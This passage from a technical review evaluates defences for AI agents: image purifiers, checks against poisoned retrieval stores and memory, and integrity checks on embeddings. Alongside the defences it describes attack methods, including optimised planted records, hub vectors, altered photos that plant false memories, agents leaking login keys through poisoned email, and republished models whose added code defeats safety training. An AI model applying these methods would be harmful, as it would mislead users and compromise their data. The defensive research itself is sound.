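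Diffusion models commonly scale brightness to run from −1 to 1, so an attack budget of 8/255 becomes a change of about 0.06. Multiplying the image by a = 0.8 shrinks that change to 0.05, and adding noise scaled by b = 0.6 buries it under noise with a typical size of 0.6. The diffusion model then has little trace of the attack to reconstruct. But the noise also hides fine detail, which the model replaces with plausible detail of its own. This is harmless in a patch of sky but could change a digit in a part number.

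DiffPure works in this way. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls it the canonical diffusion-based defence for images and also covers research on evading it. DiffPure was designed for image classifiers, which only need to name the main object in a small picture.

### Why full-resolution pages are harder

Lin and colleagues tested whether such purifiers also suit agents. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, answered TextVQA questions about photographs at their original size and picked a requested product from five cards on a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels. On the shop page, the attacker altered the photo on one wrong card so that the agent would choose it. In the main tests, the attacker knew the agent's model but not its defence. This is realistic when the agent runs on an open model, because any seller can download the same one.

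Three existing purifiers have been adapted. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise where the model's attention is concentrated. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level from each input. DiffCAP uses the image's embedding to decide when to stop adding noise.

The standard DC procedure first shrinks every picture to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model handles. This leaves the shop page with about one in eight of its pixels, and lettering 12 pixels high ends up less than 6 pixels high. The procedure lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA images by 35.7 points. When Lin and colleagues instead cut the full-size picture into overlapping tiles, purified each tile and blended them together, the loss fell to 4.0 points. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the loss was 41.5 points with shrinking and 5.9 points with tiling.

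Purification is random, so two runs on the same photograph can lead to different answers. The 4.0-point loss comes from a majority vote over 20 runs, whereas a single run loses 10.8 points on average. Each run takes 1.41 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 20 runs in sequence would take about 28 seconds, and the agent would also have to answer the question 20 times. Lin and colleagues had already shortened the process from DC's official 200 steps, which take 63.7 seconds per run, to four steps (DC-4), with no greater loss of accuracy.

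Given these results, their first requirement is that a purifier should run at full resolution and that testers should measure how much it degrades performance on the part of the input that decides the answer, using the same voting rule as the deployed agent.

In the study, attacks that changed only the strokes of letters succeeded on 64% of images, while attacks on an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 5%, so an agent cannot be protected by purifying everything except the small text. Purification also reduces accuracy in the same place, because it damages the pixels that the agent most needs. Purifying only the product photos on a shop page reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, and purifying everything else barely reduced it.

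Lin and colleagues allowed image changes of up to 64/255 for the shop. Two annotators confirmed that people can see changes of this size but still recognise the products. Some of the attacks could survive the compression and rescaling that a website applies to uploaded photos. Without a defence, the attacker's product won on 43 of 60 pages. The next table gives the agent's accuracy with each defence.

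| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy when the attacker doesn't know the defence (%) | Accuracy when the attacker knows it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise, no reconstruction | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion at one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
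| SSNI (attacked on 20 pages only) | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP (attacked on 20 pages only) | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

DC-4 reduces accuracy on clean pages by the same amount as JPEG but keeps more than twice as much accuracy on attacked pages. On 273 further pages, DC-4 kept 83.2%, while the best simple transformation with the same loss on clean pages kept 44.0%. The advantage also held on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

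Removing DC-4's attention map, which guides where the noise goes, made no clear difference, so DC-4's advantage does not come from noise placement. Estimating the noise level did harm. A fixed level kept 75.0% of attacked pages, while SSNI kept 56.7% of the same 60 pages and did equal damage to clean ones. SSNI's estimator barely distinguishes a broad, smooth alteration from ordinary content, and its output rose by only about 1% on the altered photos. Lin and colleagues therefore require a purifier to neutralise strong, web-proof changes without guessing their location or size.

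Their third requirement is that a purifier must work against attackers who know about it and beat simple transformations that use as much compute. Against such attackers, JPEG was almost useless and DC-4 lost 30 points, as the last column of the table shows. The version with more background noise did best, but its 80.8% is an upper limit because a longer or cleverer attack might do more damage. When the researchers ran the attack for three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, while DC-4 lost only 2.5 points. They did not run this check on the version with more background noise.

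Results from the shop may also overstate how well diffusion purifiers work. The shop's product photos come from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, and the purifier's diffusion model was trained on ImageNet too. The purifier could reconstruct a pump in a trade catalogue less faithfully.

### Cleaning the embedding itself

If reconstructing pixels damages detail, another option is to encode the altered picture and then repair its embedding. *CLIPure* (2025) does this for CLIP by moving the image's embedding towards values more typical of clean pictures. One version measures how typical an embedding is by its similarity to the embedding of a nearly empty caption, "a photo of a", so it needs no image generator.

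On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, CLIPure kept 72.6% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier defence. On CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images, CLIPure kept 91.1% and the best earlier defence 71.7%, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both tests used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that the paper describes as adaptive.

Related methods in Fu's survey preserve accuracy on clean images. COLA, which moves image embeddings towards the meanings of the candidate captions, raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked food photos from 0.7% to 63.8% and left clean accuracy at 84.5%. Retraining the encoder to resist attacks lowered clean accuracy far more. FARE, which does this, reduced it from 83.9% to 55.3% on the same photos.

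All these tests involve choosing one label for a whole picture. The purchasing assistant does something similar when it searches for photos that match "centrifugal pump", so CLIPure could suit that search. When the assistant reads a screenshot, however, the language model receives a separate vector for each part of the page, and no CLIPure result cited here shows whether the repair would leave a price or a part number intact.

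### Examining only the suspicious images

Most pictures an agent sees are harmless, so purifying every one wastes time and needlessly removes detail. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) first tests whether a picture needs purifying. It relies on the same fragility of attacks that SmoothShift exploits. Small alterations barely move the embedding of a clean picture but often disrupt an attack.

VALD makes ten altered views of the picture by cropping it slightly, masking some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. The encoder embeds all of them in one batch. If the views' embeddings are on average similar enough to the original's, the agent answers as usual. Kadvil and colleagues set the similarity threshold so that about 5% of clean pictures fail. This check needs no examples of attacks, unlike a probe on a screenshot-reading agent's hidden states.

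Only pictures that fail the first check go to the second, which is slower. A small vision-language model describes the original and each of the ten views, and VALD compares the embeddings of the eleven descriptions. If any two embeddings are too far apart, a larger language model, which is not given the picture, writes a new description from the points on which most of the descriptions agree.

In tests on three small models, VALD correctly recognised 93% to 96% of clean pictures as clean and caught 91.2% to 99.9% of attacked ones, depending on the model and attack. Kadvil and colleagues scored the resulting captions by their similarity to human ones. For LLaVA, one attack lowered the score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD restored it to 0.716. Clean pictures scored 0.723 with VALD on.

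A picture that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence, but one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. When 95% of the pictures were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds. The second check clears only another 0.5% to 1% of clean pictures, so it does little to lower the average. It also adds little time, because the descriptions take 18 of the 22.9 seconds and the final stage needs them anyway.

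If 50 of 1,000 pictures were attacks, VALD would flag all 50 and about 38 clean pictures, so only 57% of its flags would be correct. Each false alarm does little harm, since it normally takes about 20 seconds and VALD still produces a good caption. The right threshold depends on the kind of picture, however. When Kadvil and colleagues used the same threshold on another collection of photographs, VALD flagged more clean ones.

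The last stage also depends on the altered views producing different mistakes. Kadvil and colleagues describe a noisy picture of two motorcycles for which most views yielded a count of three. The language model reported the majority count and attributed the correct one to cropping. Adding views doesn't necessarily help. Against an attack called M-Attack, caption scores rose up to ten views but fell at twelve.

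M-Attack also shows that an attacker can make the views agree by preparing for the alterations in advance. It already accounts for cropping, and when VALD used only crops, the captions were no better than with no defence (0.359 against 0.360). Using a mixture of four alterations raised the score to 0.673. All three attacks in the study predate VALD, so the study doesn't test it against an attacker who prepares for the whole mixture.

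### Comparing one source with another

Altered views of one picture can all contain the same error, which a separate source of data may not share. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems that recognise human activity from wearable motion sensors. Such a system turns the readings into a written description, and a language model then names the activity. An attack on the readings or the text could make a fall look like ordinary walking.

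AegisAgent first sanitises both sources. It damps readings that lie unusually far from the median and removes or discounts suspicious words. It then checks whether the motion data fit the text and context. One part compares their meaning. Another lines up two sequences in time and computes

score = 1 / (1 + d / T)

where d is the mismatch that remains after the best alignment and T is the length of the window. For a window of 100 readings, a mismatch of 50 scores 0.67, and a mismatch of 100 scores 0.5. AegisAgent treats anything below 0.6 as a conflict. It then has the language model reason along several separate paths and combines their results. Any path can force a new attempt.

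Wang and colleagues tried 15 attacks on five recognition systems, each with four language models. The defence reduced the average attack success rate from about 61% to 32% and took 78.6 milliseconds per query on a workstation. A 32% success rate is still too high for a fall alarm.

The full system detected 85% of attacks on average. Detection fell to 53–57% without the sanitiser, to 46–49% without the consistency check, and to 7–8% without the reasoning stage. The sanitiser and the consistency check evidently complement each other here, although detection depends most on the final reasoning stage.

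The comparison with rival defences is weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues present a detection rate of 93.0% and an attack success rate of 27.2% as AegisAgent's averages, but these figures match its best single configuration. They also report that one rival, a text-only defence, left attack success at 74.3%, which is higher than any rate they report with no defence. They give no false alarm rate.

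For the purchasing assistant, a similar check would compare the photo of a pump with its written specification, or the warehouse camera's count with the stock ledger. The stock comparison is more useful if different people control the camera and the ledger, because a dishonest seller supplies both the photo and the specification and can make them match.

### Choosing a cleaner

Cleaning destroys small text and fine detail first, so a score on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how well an agent will read part numbers in cleaned images. The caption scores used for VALD would hardly change if a description gave "pump 4120" as "pump 4128". VALD's final stage also favours main objects and drops details that appear in only a few descriptions, which could include a price legible in only one view.

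A fair test for the purchasing assistant would use real supplier pages and its real tasks: finding the right pump, copying its part number and reading its price. Each task needs separate results with and without the cleaner, because an average could hide a serious loss in one of them. The assistant should use the same image resolution as in service and clean each picture the same number of times. Repeating the test with altered photos on the same pages would show how much protection the cleaner gives, to weigh against the lost accuracy. Someone who knows how the cleaner works should make some of those alterations.

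SmoothShift is a sensible first choice when time is short, and VALD is a sensible first choice when most images are clean and a rough description is enough. DC-4 has the best evidence on shop pages, but nobody has compared it with SmoothShift on the same attacks. SmoothShift's tests include no diffusion purifier, and its main results come from attacks that were not designed to account for rescaling or blur.

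If the assistant takes prices and part numbers from the page's underlying text and uses the screenshot only to judge photos, it can purify the photos more heavily without risking a wrong digit. This removes some of the conflict between purifying images and keeping their text readable. It also closes a gap that better purifiers would leave open, because a purifier that preserves small print will also preserve any instruction the seller has written in the picture.

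## Checking the document store and the agent's memory

Text cleaning can't recognise a false bank account number that comes without an instruction, so a note containing one may already be in the purchasing assistant's store. The note does no harm until a search returns it. A defender can look for such notes in the store, change the search so that they rank lower, or examine the passages the search returns.

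### How a planted record reaches the top

A search usually returns only a few records, often the five closest to the question. The language model then answers with those records in its context, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search returns five records, a planted record only has to be closer to the question than the fifth-closest legitimate record to reach the model.

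Malicious text rarely gets that close by accident. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested 100 questions on each of 11 public collections, which held about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted one text with an instruction to answer "Yes". Without added words, the text never reached the top five results. After a program added a few words to move the text's embedding towards the question, it reached the top five for nearly every question on seven collections, and typically for more than 80% on harder ones, such as the web passages of MS MARCO. The program needed only ordinary access to the encoder's interface and cost about $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's encoders.

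According to the abstract, retrieval was near 100% across 11 collections and eight encoders, but the comparison of encoders used only one collection, FiQA, which consists of financial questions. All eight encoders were vulnerable on that collection, including the largest and newest.

The size of a collection made no visible difference to whether the attack succeeded, but the quality of its legitimate documents did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-ranked legitimate document's similarity to the question averaged 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. A store with many good answers to a question is therefore harder to poison than one with a single mediocre answer.

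Chang and colleagues also planted single emails in a real office mailbox and had agents answer ten common questions about its contents. In a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o, the agents executed the attacker's code and sent out private login keys in up to 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent did this in at most 4% of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent that runs code trusted what another agent passed to it and never saw the email.

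Each of those texts targeted one question, but a single record can also come up in many searches. For example, let the vectors (3, 4, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4) now represent three questions. An attacker who plants a record with their sum, (7, 10, 4), as its vector gets similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.72 with the three questions, respectively. A legitimate record with a similarity of 0.65 to the third question would rank below the planted one, even if the planted one has nothing to do with the subject.

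A hub is a record that is near unusually many queries. Some hubs occur naturally in collections of long vectors, and attackers can also make them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on searching for images with text captions. A single hub, built from 100 random queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

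### Scanning the store for hubs

Habler and colleagues built a scanner that looks for hubs before any user asks a question. It runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them taken from random records and half from the centres of groups of similar records. For each query it finds the 20 nearest records, giving more weight to those that rank higher or are closer. The total shows how often each record comes up, which is its hub rate. The scanner then computes

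score = (hub rate − median hub rate) / MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the hub rates from their own median.

Suppose seven records have hub rates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40%. The median is 3. The distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 37, and their median is 1, so the last record scores (40 − 3) / 1 = 37. A score based on the mean and standard deviation would be 2.4, because that record inflates both.

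The scanner also checks whether a record comes up for unrelated topics by measuring how its hits are spread across groups of queries. The spread is 0 if all the hits come from one group and 1 if they are even across all groups. Hubs aimed at every kind of query had a spread of 0.92, while hubs aimed at one topic had 0.06. On food photos, adding this measure increased the share of hubs found at a fixed number of alerts by 10 to 20 percentage points.

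An alert budget is the share of records a person is prepared to inspect. On two image collections of about 5,000 items, each containing ten planted hubs, a budget of 0.2% meant inspecting the ten highest-scoring items in each. Nine of those ten were planted hubs, which gives the reported recall of 90%. With double the budget, the twenty items inspected included all ten hubs and ten false alarms.

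The same 0.2% budget produces far more alerts to check in a larger index. With a million records, it produces 2,000. If the index still contained only ten hubs and the scan found nine, the other 1,991 alerts would be false.

Habler and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold of 10 to reduce this workload. The planted hubs in their small collections scored 13 to 17, while even the top 2,000 of a million MS MARCO passages scored below 10. They didn't plant any hubs among the million passages, however, so the study doesn't show what a planted hub would score there. Someone adopting the threshold should first plant harmless test hubs in their own index to check that they score above 10.

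Detecting hubs aimed at a single topic requires a separate scan for each topic. Habler and colleagues ran a test with 15 harmless general hubs and ten malicious ones aimed at one topic. The AUROC was 0.995, but the harmless hubs filled the alert budget, so the scan found none of the malicious ones. When they restricted the queries to the targeted topic, the scan found all ten. The purchasing assistant's owner could run one scan with questions about pumps and another with questions about payments, preferably taken from real logs.

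Habler and colleagues made the planted hubs in these tests by optimising vectors directly in embedding space. If the store keeps the text beside each vector, re-encoding the text and comparing the result with the stored vector would be a simpler way to expose such hubs, but it would miss a hub whose text produces its vector. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to the scanner.

A record planted for a single question isn't a hub, so this scan will probably miss it. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, proposes monitoring how much of a record's use comes from sensitive questions:

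share = retrievals for sensitive questions / all retrievals

If nine of a record's ten retrievals are for questions about bank details, its share is 0.9. A legitimate record of a supplier's bank details would have a similar share, so reviewers can use the share only to decide which records to check. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the method found 66.7% of planted documents in a Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% in a collection of computer security questions.

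### Adding keywords to the search

Changing the search method can keep a planted record out of the results even if no scan has found it. The best-tested change adds a keyword score called BM25, which is high for records that share words, especially rare words, with the question. A nonsense string that moves a record's embedding closer to the question's may share few words with the question and so add little to the record's BM25 score.

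Thornton rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each question and combines them:

combined score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × keyword score

Suppose a planted record has a vector score of 1.0 and a keyword score of 0.1, and an honest record has 0.8 and 0.9. With α = 0.7, the planted record gets 0.73 and the honest one 0.83, so the honest record moves ahead.

Each of Thornton's attacks planted two documents, one that looked harmless and one that gave harmful advice. He counted an attack as a success only if both appeared in the results for the target question and came up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, so that they stayed inconspicuous. The next table lists retrieval and this stricter measure separately.

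| Attack | Search and collection | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and inconspicuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at vectors only | Vectors only, 67,941 security posts | 38% | 6% |
| Aimed at vectors only | Combined, 67,941 security posts | 0% | 0% |
| Aimed at both scores | Combined, sample of 2,000 security posts | 100% | 20–44% |
| Aimed at vectors only | Combined, sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles | 100% | 0% |

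Thornton describes the defence as cutting attack success from 38% to 0%, or to 20–44% when attackers aim at both scores. These figures come from columns that report different measures. On either measure, attacks aimed at both scores succeeded more often than the original attacks did on undefended search, although the smaller collection may have made them easier. On Wikipedia, combined search didn't block any of the pairs, even when the attack ignored keywords. Thornton counts those attacks as failures because the documents also came up for harmless questions, but users would still receive them.

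Combined search is still worth using, because it stopped all 50 attacks on the full security collection and makes an attacker do well on two scores. It may also suit a purchasing assistant whose buyers search for exact part numbers. Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight, but in his tests, raising their weight from 30% to 70% increased the success rate of attacks on both scores from 20% to 44%. He didn't measure how the weighting affects ordinary searches.

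Some other simple defences are less useful. Chang and colleagues found that rewording the user's question reduced retrieval of their planted texts by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and that preparing the texts for several wordings restored it. They also defeated a filter for improbable text with a simple change that made the planted texts more predictable than genuine documents. Their study didn't cover combined search, or reranking, in which a second model reorders the results.

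### Finding the part of a record that makes it rank highly

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that test records piece by piece. Both rely on the fact that an added string usually occupies only part of a record, while a legitimate record tends to be relevant throughout.

RAGPart cuts each record into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in every possible group of k. It then runs a separate search for each group and keeps the records that appear most often in the results. With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten groups. Suppose one fragment of a planted record scores 0.9 against the question and the other four score 0.1. Groups that include the strong fragment average (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37, and the rest average 0.1. A legitimate record whose fragments all score 0.6 ranks higher in every group.

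Pathmanathan and colleagues also derive a condition under which this vote excludes a planted record. They assume that a group misleads the search only if it contains at least two of the record's n poisoned fragments. The vote is safe if such groups make up less than half of the total:

C(N, k) − C(N − n, k) − n × C(N − n, k − 1) < ½ × C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k fragments from N. With N = 5, k = 3 and n = 2, the left side is 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, which is below 5, so the condition holds. With three poisoned fragments (n = 3), the left side is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7, so the condition fails. An attacker who writes the whole record can defeat the guarantee by poisoning every fragment. The guarantee also fails if one strong fragment can mislead a group.

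RAGMask starts with more search results than it needs. It hides short stretches of each record in turn, measures the record's similarity to the question again, and removes any stretch whose absence lowers that score by at least a set threshold. For example, if hiding a stretch lowers a record's score from 0.82 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.2, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the shortened records again. This could also lower the rank of a legitimate record that matches a buyer's question only because of one part number.

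The two methods need computation at different times. With N = 5 and k = 3, RAGPart embeds five fragments per record in advance, then runs ten searches per question. RAGMask leaves the store unchanged, but checking 20 records of 500 tokens in 10-token stretches takes 1,000 embeddings per question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on FiQA and on Natural Questions, a collection of 2.7 million documents, using four encoders and four kinds of attack. Both methods lowered the success rate of all four attacks. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, while RAGMask preserved more of the useful search results. A filter for improbable text failed against planted documents written in ordinary language, which were more predictable than clean ones.

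The attacks in these tests added material to documents that were irrelevant to the question, which is where piecewise tests should work best. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a false sentence that is about the question, such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France. The record with the false bank account is a similar case. Every part is relevant to a question about paying the supplier, so hiding any part lowers the score just as it would for the true record.

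### Passages that agree too closely

An attacker trying to mislead the model may plant several passages that support each other. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardRAG* that such passages tend to be closer together than genuine ones. In 896 of 900 cases, the planted passages were on average closer to each other than to the genuine passages retrieved with them.

Their method, GuardRAG, retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest. To decide how close two passages must be to belong together, it measures each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour and looks for the largest gap. If the distances are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.62 and 0.66, the largest gap is between 0.35 and 0.62, and the limit is its midpoint, 0.485. Each group of three or more passages then gets a score:

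suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) / average distance from the group's centre

A group of five with a relevance of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.3 scores 4.8. A looser group of three with a relevance of 0.75 and an average distance of 0.5 scores 2.1. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and passes everything else to the language model.

GuardRAG only works if agreement between passages is a sign of an attack. When Jiao and colleagues filled clean search results with honest passages that paraphrased each other, GuardRAG removed 3.56 passages per question and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on unmodified results. If an attacker plants only one or two passages, they are too few to meet GuardRAG's minimum group size. If the honest passages are similar to each other, GuardRAG could even remove them and leave the false ones. An attacker who knew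 the defence and chose dissimilar passages succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence.

Another method checks whether the same words in several passages are driving the answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, call it TRACE. It measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will produce the words "Yes, the answer is:". For a token with embedding x,

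influence = length of the gradient of log P("Yes, the answer is:" | passage) with respect to x

The gradient measures how fast the log-probability changes as x changes. TRACE looks for influential phrases that recur across passages, then repeats the measurement with each phrase as the text to be predicted. If the same influential words still recur, it raises an alert. In the balanced setting, an alert requires recurrence in at least four of five passages in the first round and at least three in the second.

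With this setting, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacked searches at a false alarm rate of 13.2%. If 10 of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. The false alarm rate rose to 39.2% on 17 sets of genuine passages that strongly agreed on the answer. Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE as a first check, followed by a more accurate one. They say its scope excludes attacks that use a single planted document.

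TRACE found the attacker's intended answer in about 81% of attacked searches in the balanced setting, which can help a reviewer check an alert. For example, a reviewer who sees that a new bank account number caused the alert can compare it with earlier invoices. The method took about one second per question with two of the three models timed and nine seconds with the third. It needs gradients, so it requires an open model.

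### Answering from each passage separately

GuardRAG treats close agreement as a warning, but agreement between independent passages is also good evidence that an answer is right. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) relies on this kind of agreement. The language model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system combines the answers, so a planted passage can change only the answer generated from it. If these separate calls have no access to tools, an instruction hidden in one passage also can't make the agent send an email.

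In its simplest form, the combination is a vote, and the condition for a guarantee follows from counting. Suppose an attacker controls at most m of the retrieved passages. Among the honest passages that remain, c give the right answer, and at most w give any one wrong answer. The attacker can add m votes to that wrong answer, so the right one is certain to win if

c > w + m

When m = 3 of ten passages are planted, seven are honest. If five of the honest passages give the right answer and one gives the rival answer, the right answer wins by at least 5 to 4. If only four give the right answer and one still gives the rival, the attacker can force a tie. With five planted passages out of ten, the right answer is not guaranteed to win even if all five honest passages give it.

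Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this requires several passages, each sufficient to answer the question, and a model call for every passage. The first requirement is hard to meet when the answer combines facts from different passages. One passage might give the pump's flow rate and another the rate the site needs, and neither is enough on its own to tell whether the pump is suitable.

Jiao and colleagues compared RobustRAG with GuardRAG and with ReliabilityRAG, a later method by Shen and colleagues that also takes the reliability of each passage into account. Every method received the same ten candidate passages, with either three or five planted. Averaging the results over three sets of questions gives these attack success rates, in percent:

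| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 31.0 | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| RobustRAG | 27.0 | 33.3 | 27.7 | 70.0 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 16.7 | 41.0 | 14.7 | 40.0 |
| GuardRAG | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |

RobustRAG helped Llama considerably when three passages were planted but didn't help GPT-4o. With five planted, the attacker controls half the passages, so the condition for RobustRAG's guarantee can't hold. GuardRAG did best throughout, but these attacks planted the compact groups it looks for, and the table doesn't include the attacker who knew about GuardRAG.

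If a document store records who wrote each passage, the system can make voting safer by counting one vote per author instead of one per passage. Five planted notes from the same outside account would then count as one vote, while five colleagues who independently agree would still count as five. This doesn't help if the attacker can open many accounts, or if the authors all copied the same false source.

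### Long-term memory

An agent's memory is harder to check in this way because it often contains only one record of an event. The buyer may have mentioned a pump's breakdown once, in a conversation last March. There are then no other records to compare in a vote, and a planted record about the breakdown has few others to outrank in a search.

*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) studies attacks on pictures that a user shares with an agent. The attacker can change a picture in ways people don't notice, but can't alter any text, write to the memory directly, or access the agent's models, encoder or stored records. The changes could come from a compromised image host, a tampered software component between the camera and the agent, or a web page whose picture the agent saves.

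In the first type of attack, the conversation already describes the event in the picture. The buyer might send a photo of a broken pump and discuss the repair, and the altered photo could lead the agent to remember a different make. Months later, the agent might recommend the make that broke. Of these attacks, 61.6% succeeded. In the second type, the picture introduces a subject the agent has no record of, and 58.4% of the attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent retrieved the altered record and gave an answer close to the attacker's false content.

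Switching encoders would have stopped some of the planted texts described earlier, but it would do little against Bouzidi and colleagues' attack, which doesn't depend on knowing the agent's encoder. A text that Chang and colleagues prepared for a small Qwen encoder reached the top five for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's encoder. Bouzidi and colleagues prepared their pictures with three publicly available versions of CLIP, then used them against five memory systems whose components they treated as unknown.

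Storing less does not guarantee protection either. Some memory systems summarise or merge records, but the weakness persisted across all five designs, including one that stores summaries written by a language model. This is probably because the model bases its description on the altered picture. If it writes "Brand B pump, cracked housing" under a photo of a Brand A pump, the false memory is now ordinary text. A rule that saves only useful facts may well keep that text, and deleting the picture later won't correct it.

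Comparing a picture with the accompanying conversation could expose the first type of attack, because the text still describes the real event. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a consistency check at storage can't detect the second type, where the user's message is neutral and the only description comes from the altered picture. The system could instead clean pictures before it describes or stores them. It should also record which summaries came from which picture, so that someone who discovers an altered picture can delete everything derived from it.

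### Attacks on deployed products

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on widely used products. Habler and colleagues report that Zenity Labs, a security firm, needed only one document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently give false information. Another firm, Noma Security, showed that hidden instructions in a shared Google document could make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability through which a malicious email could extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

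Habler and colleagues list the Copilot and Gemini cases as real-world attack incidents, but security researchers discovered and disclosed both. Researchers also found EchoLeak. These cases show that deployed products were vulnerable, but not how often criminals poison document stores or agent memories. Victims may not report such attacks, because a wrong answer from a poisoned record looks much like an ordinary mistake by the model.

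## Accepting embeddings and hidden states made elsewhere

The purchasing assistant takes in ready-made embeddings from the catalogue service and a KV cache from the logistics agent, and no text cleaner can inspect either. If the senders supply only numbers, the assistant's owner can't re-encode the originals and compare.

The owner can still ask whether the file could run someone else's code when opened, whether somebody altered it on the way, and whether its content is misleading. These questions need separate checks, because a file can open safely and arrive unaltered but still contain embeddings that make a poor pump look like the best match for every search.

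### Files that carry code

Some file formats can store code alongside the numbers in an embedding or hidden state. Loading a file in Python's pickle format, for example, can run that code. The simplest protection is to accept only formats that hold plain numbers and their dimensions, and to check the stated dimensions before reserving memory.

Shared models often come with their own code, which gives attackers another way to tamper with them. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who republishes an open model with an added file of code. When a user's request contains certain words, the code alters the embeddings of those words before the rest of the model processes them. The model's weights and the user's text stay the same, so scanning either one finds nothing. In tests on six open models with 150 harmful requests, an average of 96.43% of attempts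 produced an answer that safety training should have prevented, while ordinary requests still worked normally. The researchers conclude that model security needs integrity checks on the embeddings themselves.

One possible remedy is a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. The owner can compare the hashes of a downloaded model with those from the original developer. In this attack, the hash of the weights alone would match, so the owner has to compare the hashes of every file in the package. The reference hashes also have to come from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who publishes both the package and its hashes can make them match.

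Another remedy is to map each vector to its nearest vocabulary token. A text model's embedding layer is essentially a table with one vector per token, so an unaltered layer produces only vectors from that table. Suppose "pay" has the vector (2, 1), "play" has (1, 3), and the vector for "pay" is altered to (2.4, 1.2). The altered vector is 0.45 from "pay" and 2.28 from "play", so the mapping restores (2, 1). The distance of 0.45 also indicates that the vector was altered, since an unaltered vector would be at distance 0 from its token.

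This mapping should undo small alterations, but a large one could move the vector closer to the wrong word. The mapping has to run after any code that could alter the vectors, and outside the attacker's package, which could otherwise switch it off. It doesn't work for vectors that never came from the table, such as encoded images or most ready-made embeddings.

### What geometry can reveal about ready-made embeddings

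People already use ready-made embeddings of satellite data. Google's AlphaEarth model condenses a year of observations of a place into 64 numbers, so users can compare places without processing any images. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the environment by searching 12.1 million of these vectors from the continental United States. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.79 with the search and 3.03 when the agent's model relied only on what it had learned in training, so the vectors affect the quality of the answers, and faulty vectors can lead the agent to wrong ones.

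The easiest checks cover a vector's dimension, values and length. Each AlphaEarth vector, for example, must contain 64 finite numbers. If a provider scales its vectors to length 1, any other length suggests damage or tampering. These checks catch corrupted files and mixed-up products, but an attacker can easily produce a vector with the right dimension and length.

A vector's neighbours are more informative. Rahman and colleagues found that, across most of the data, the nearest vectors represented physically similar places. A vector labelled as desert whose neighbours are all wetlands would therefore be worth checking. The scan for hubs also works here, because it needs only the vectors.

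It is harder to define what a normal vector looks like overall. The researchers measured how many directions the data effectively use with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

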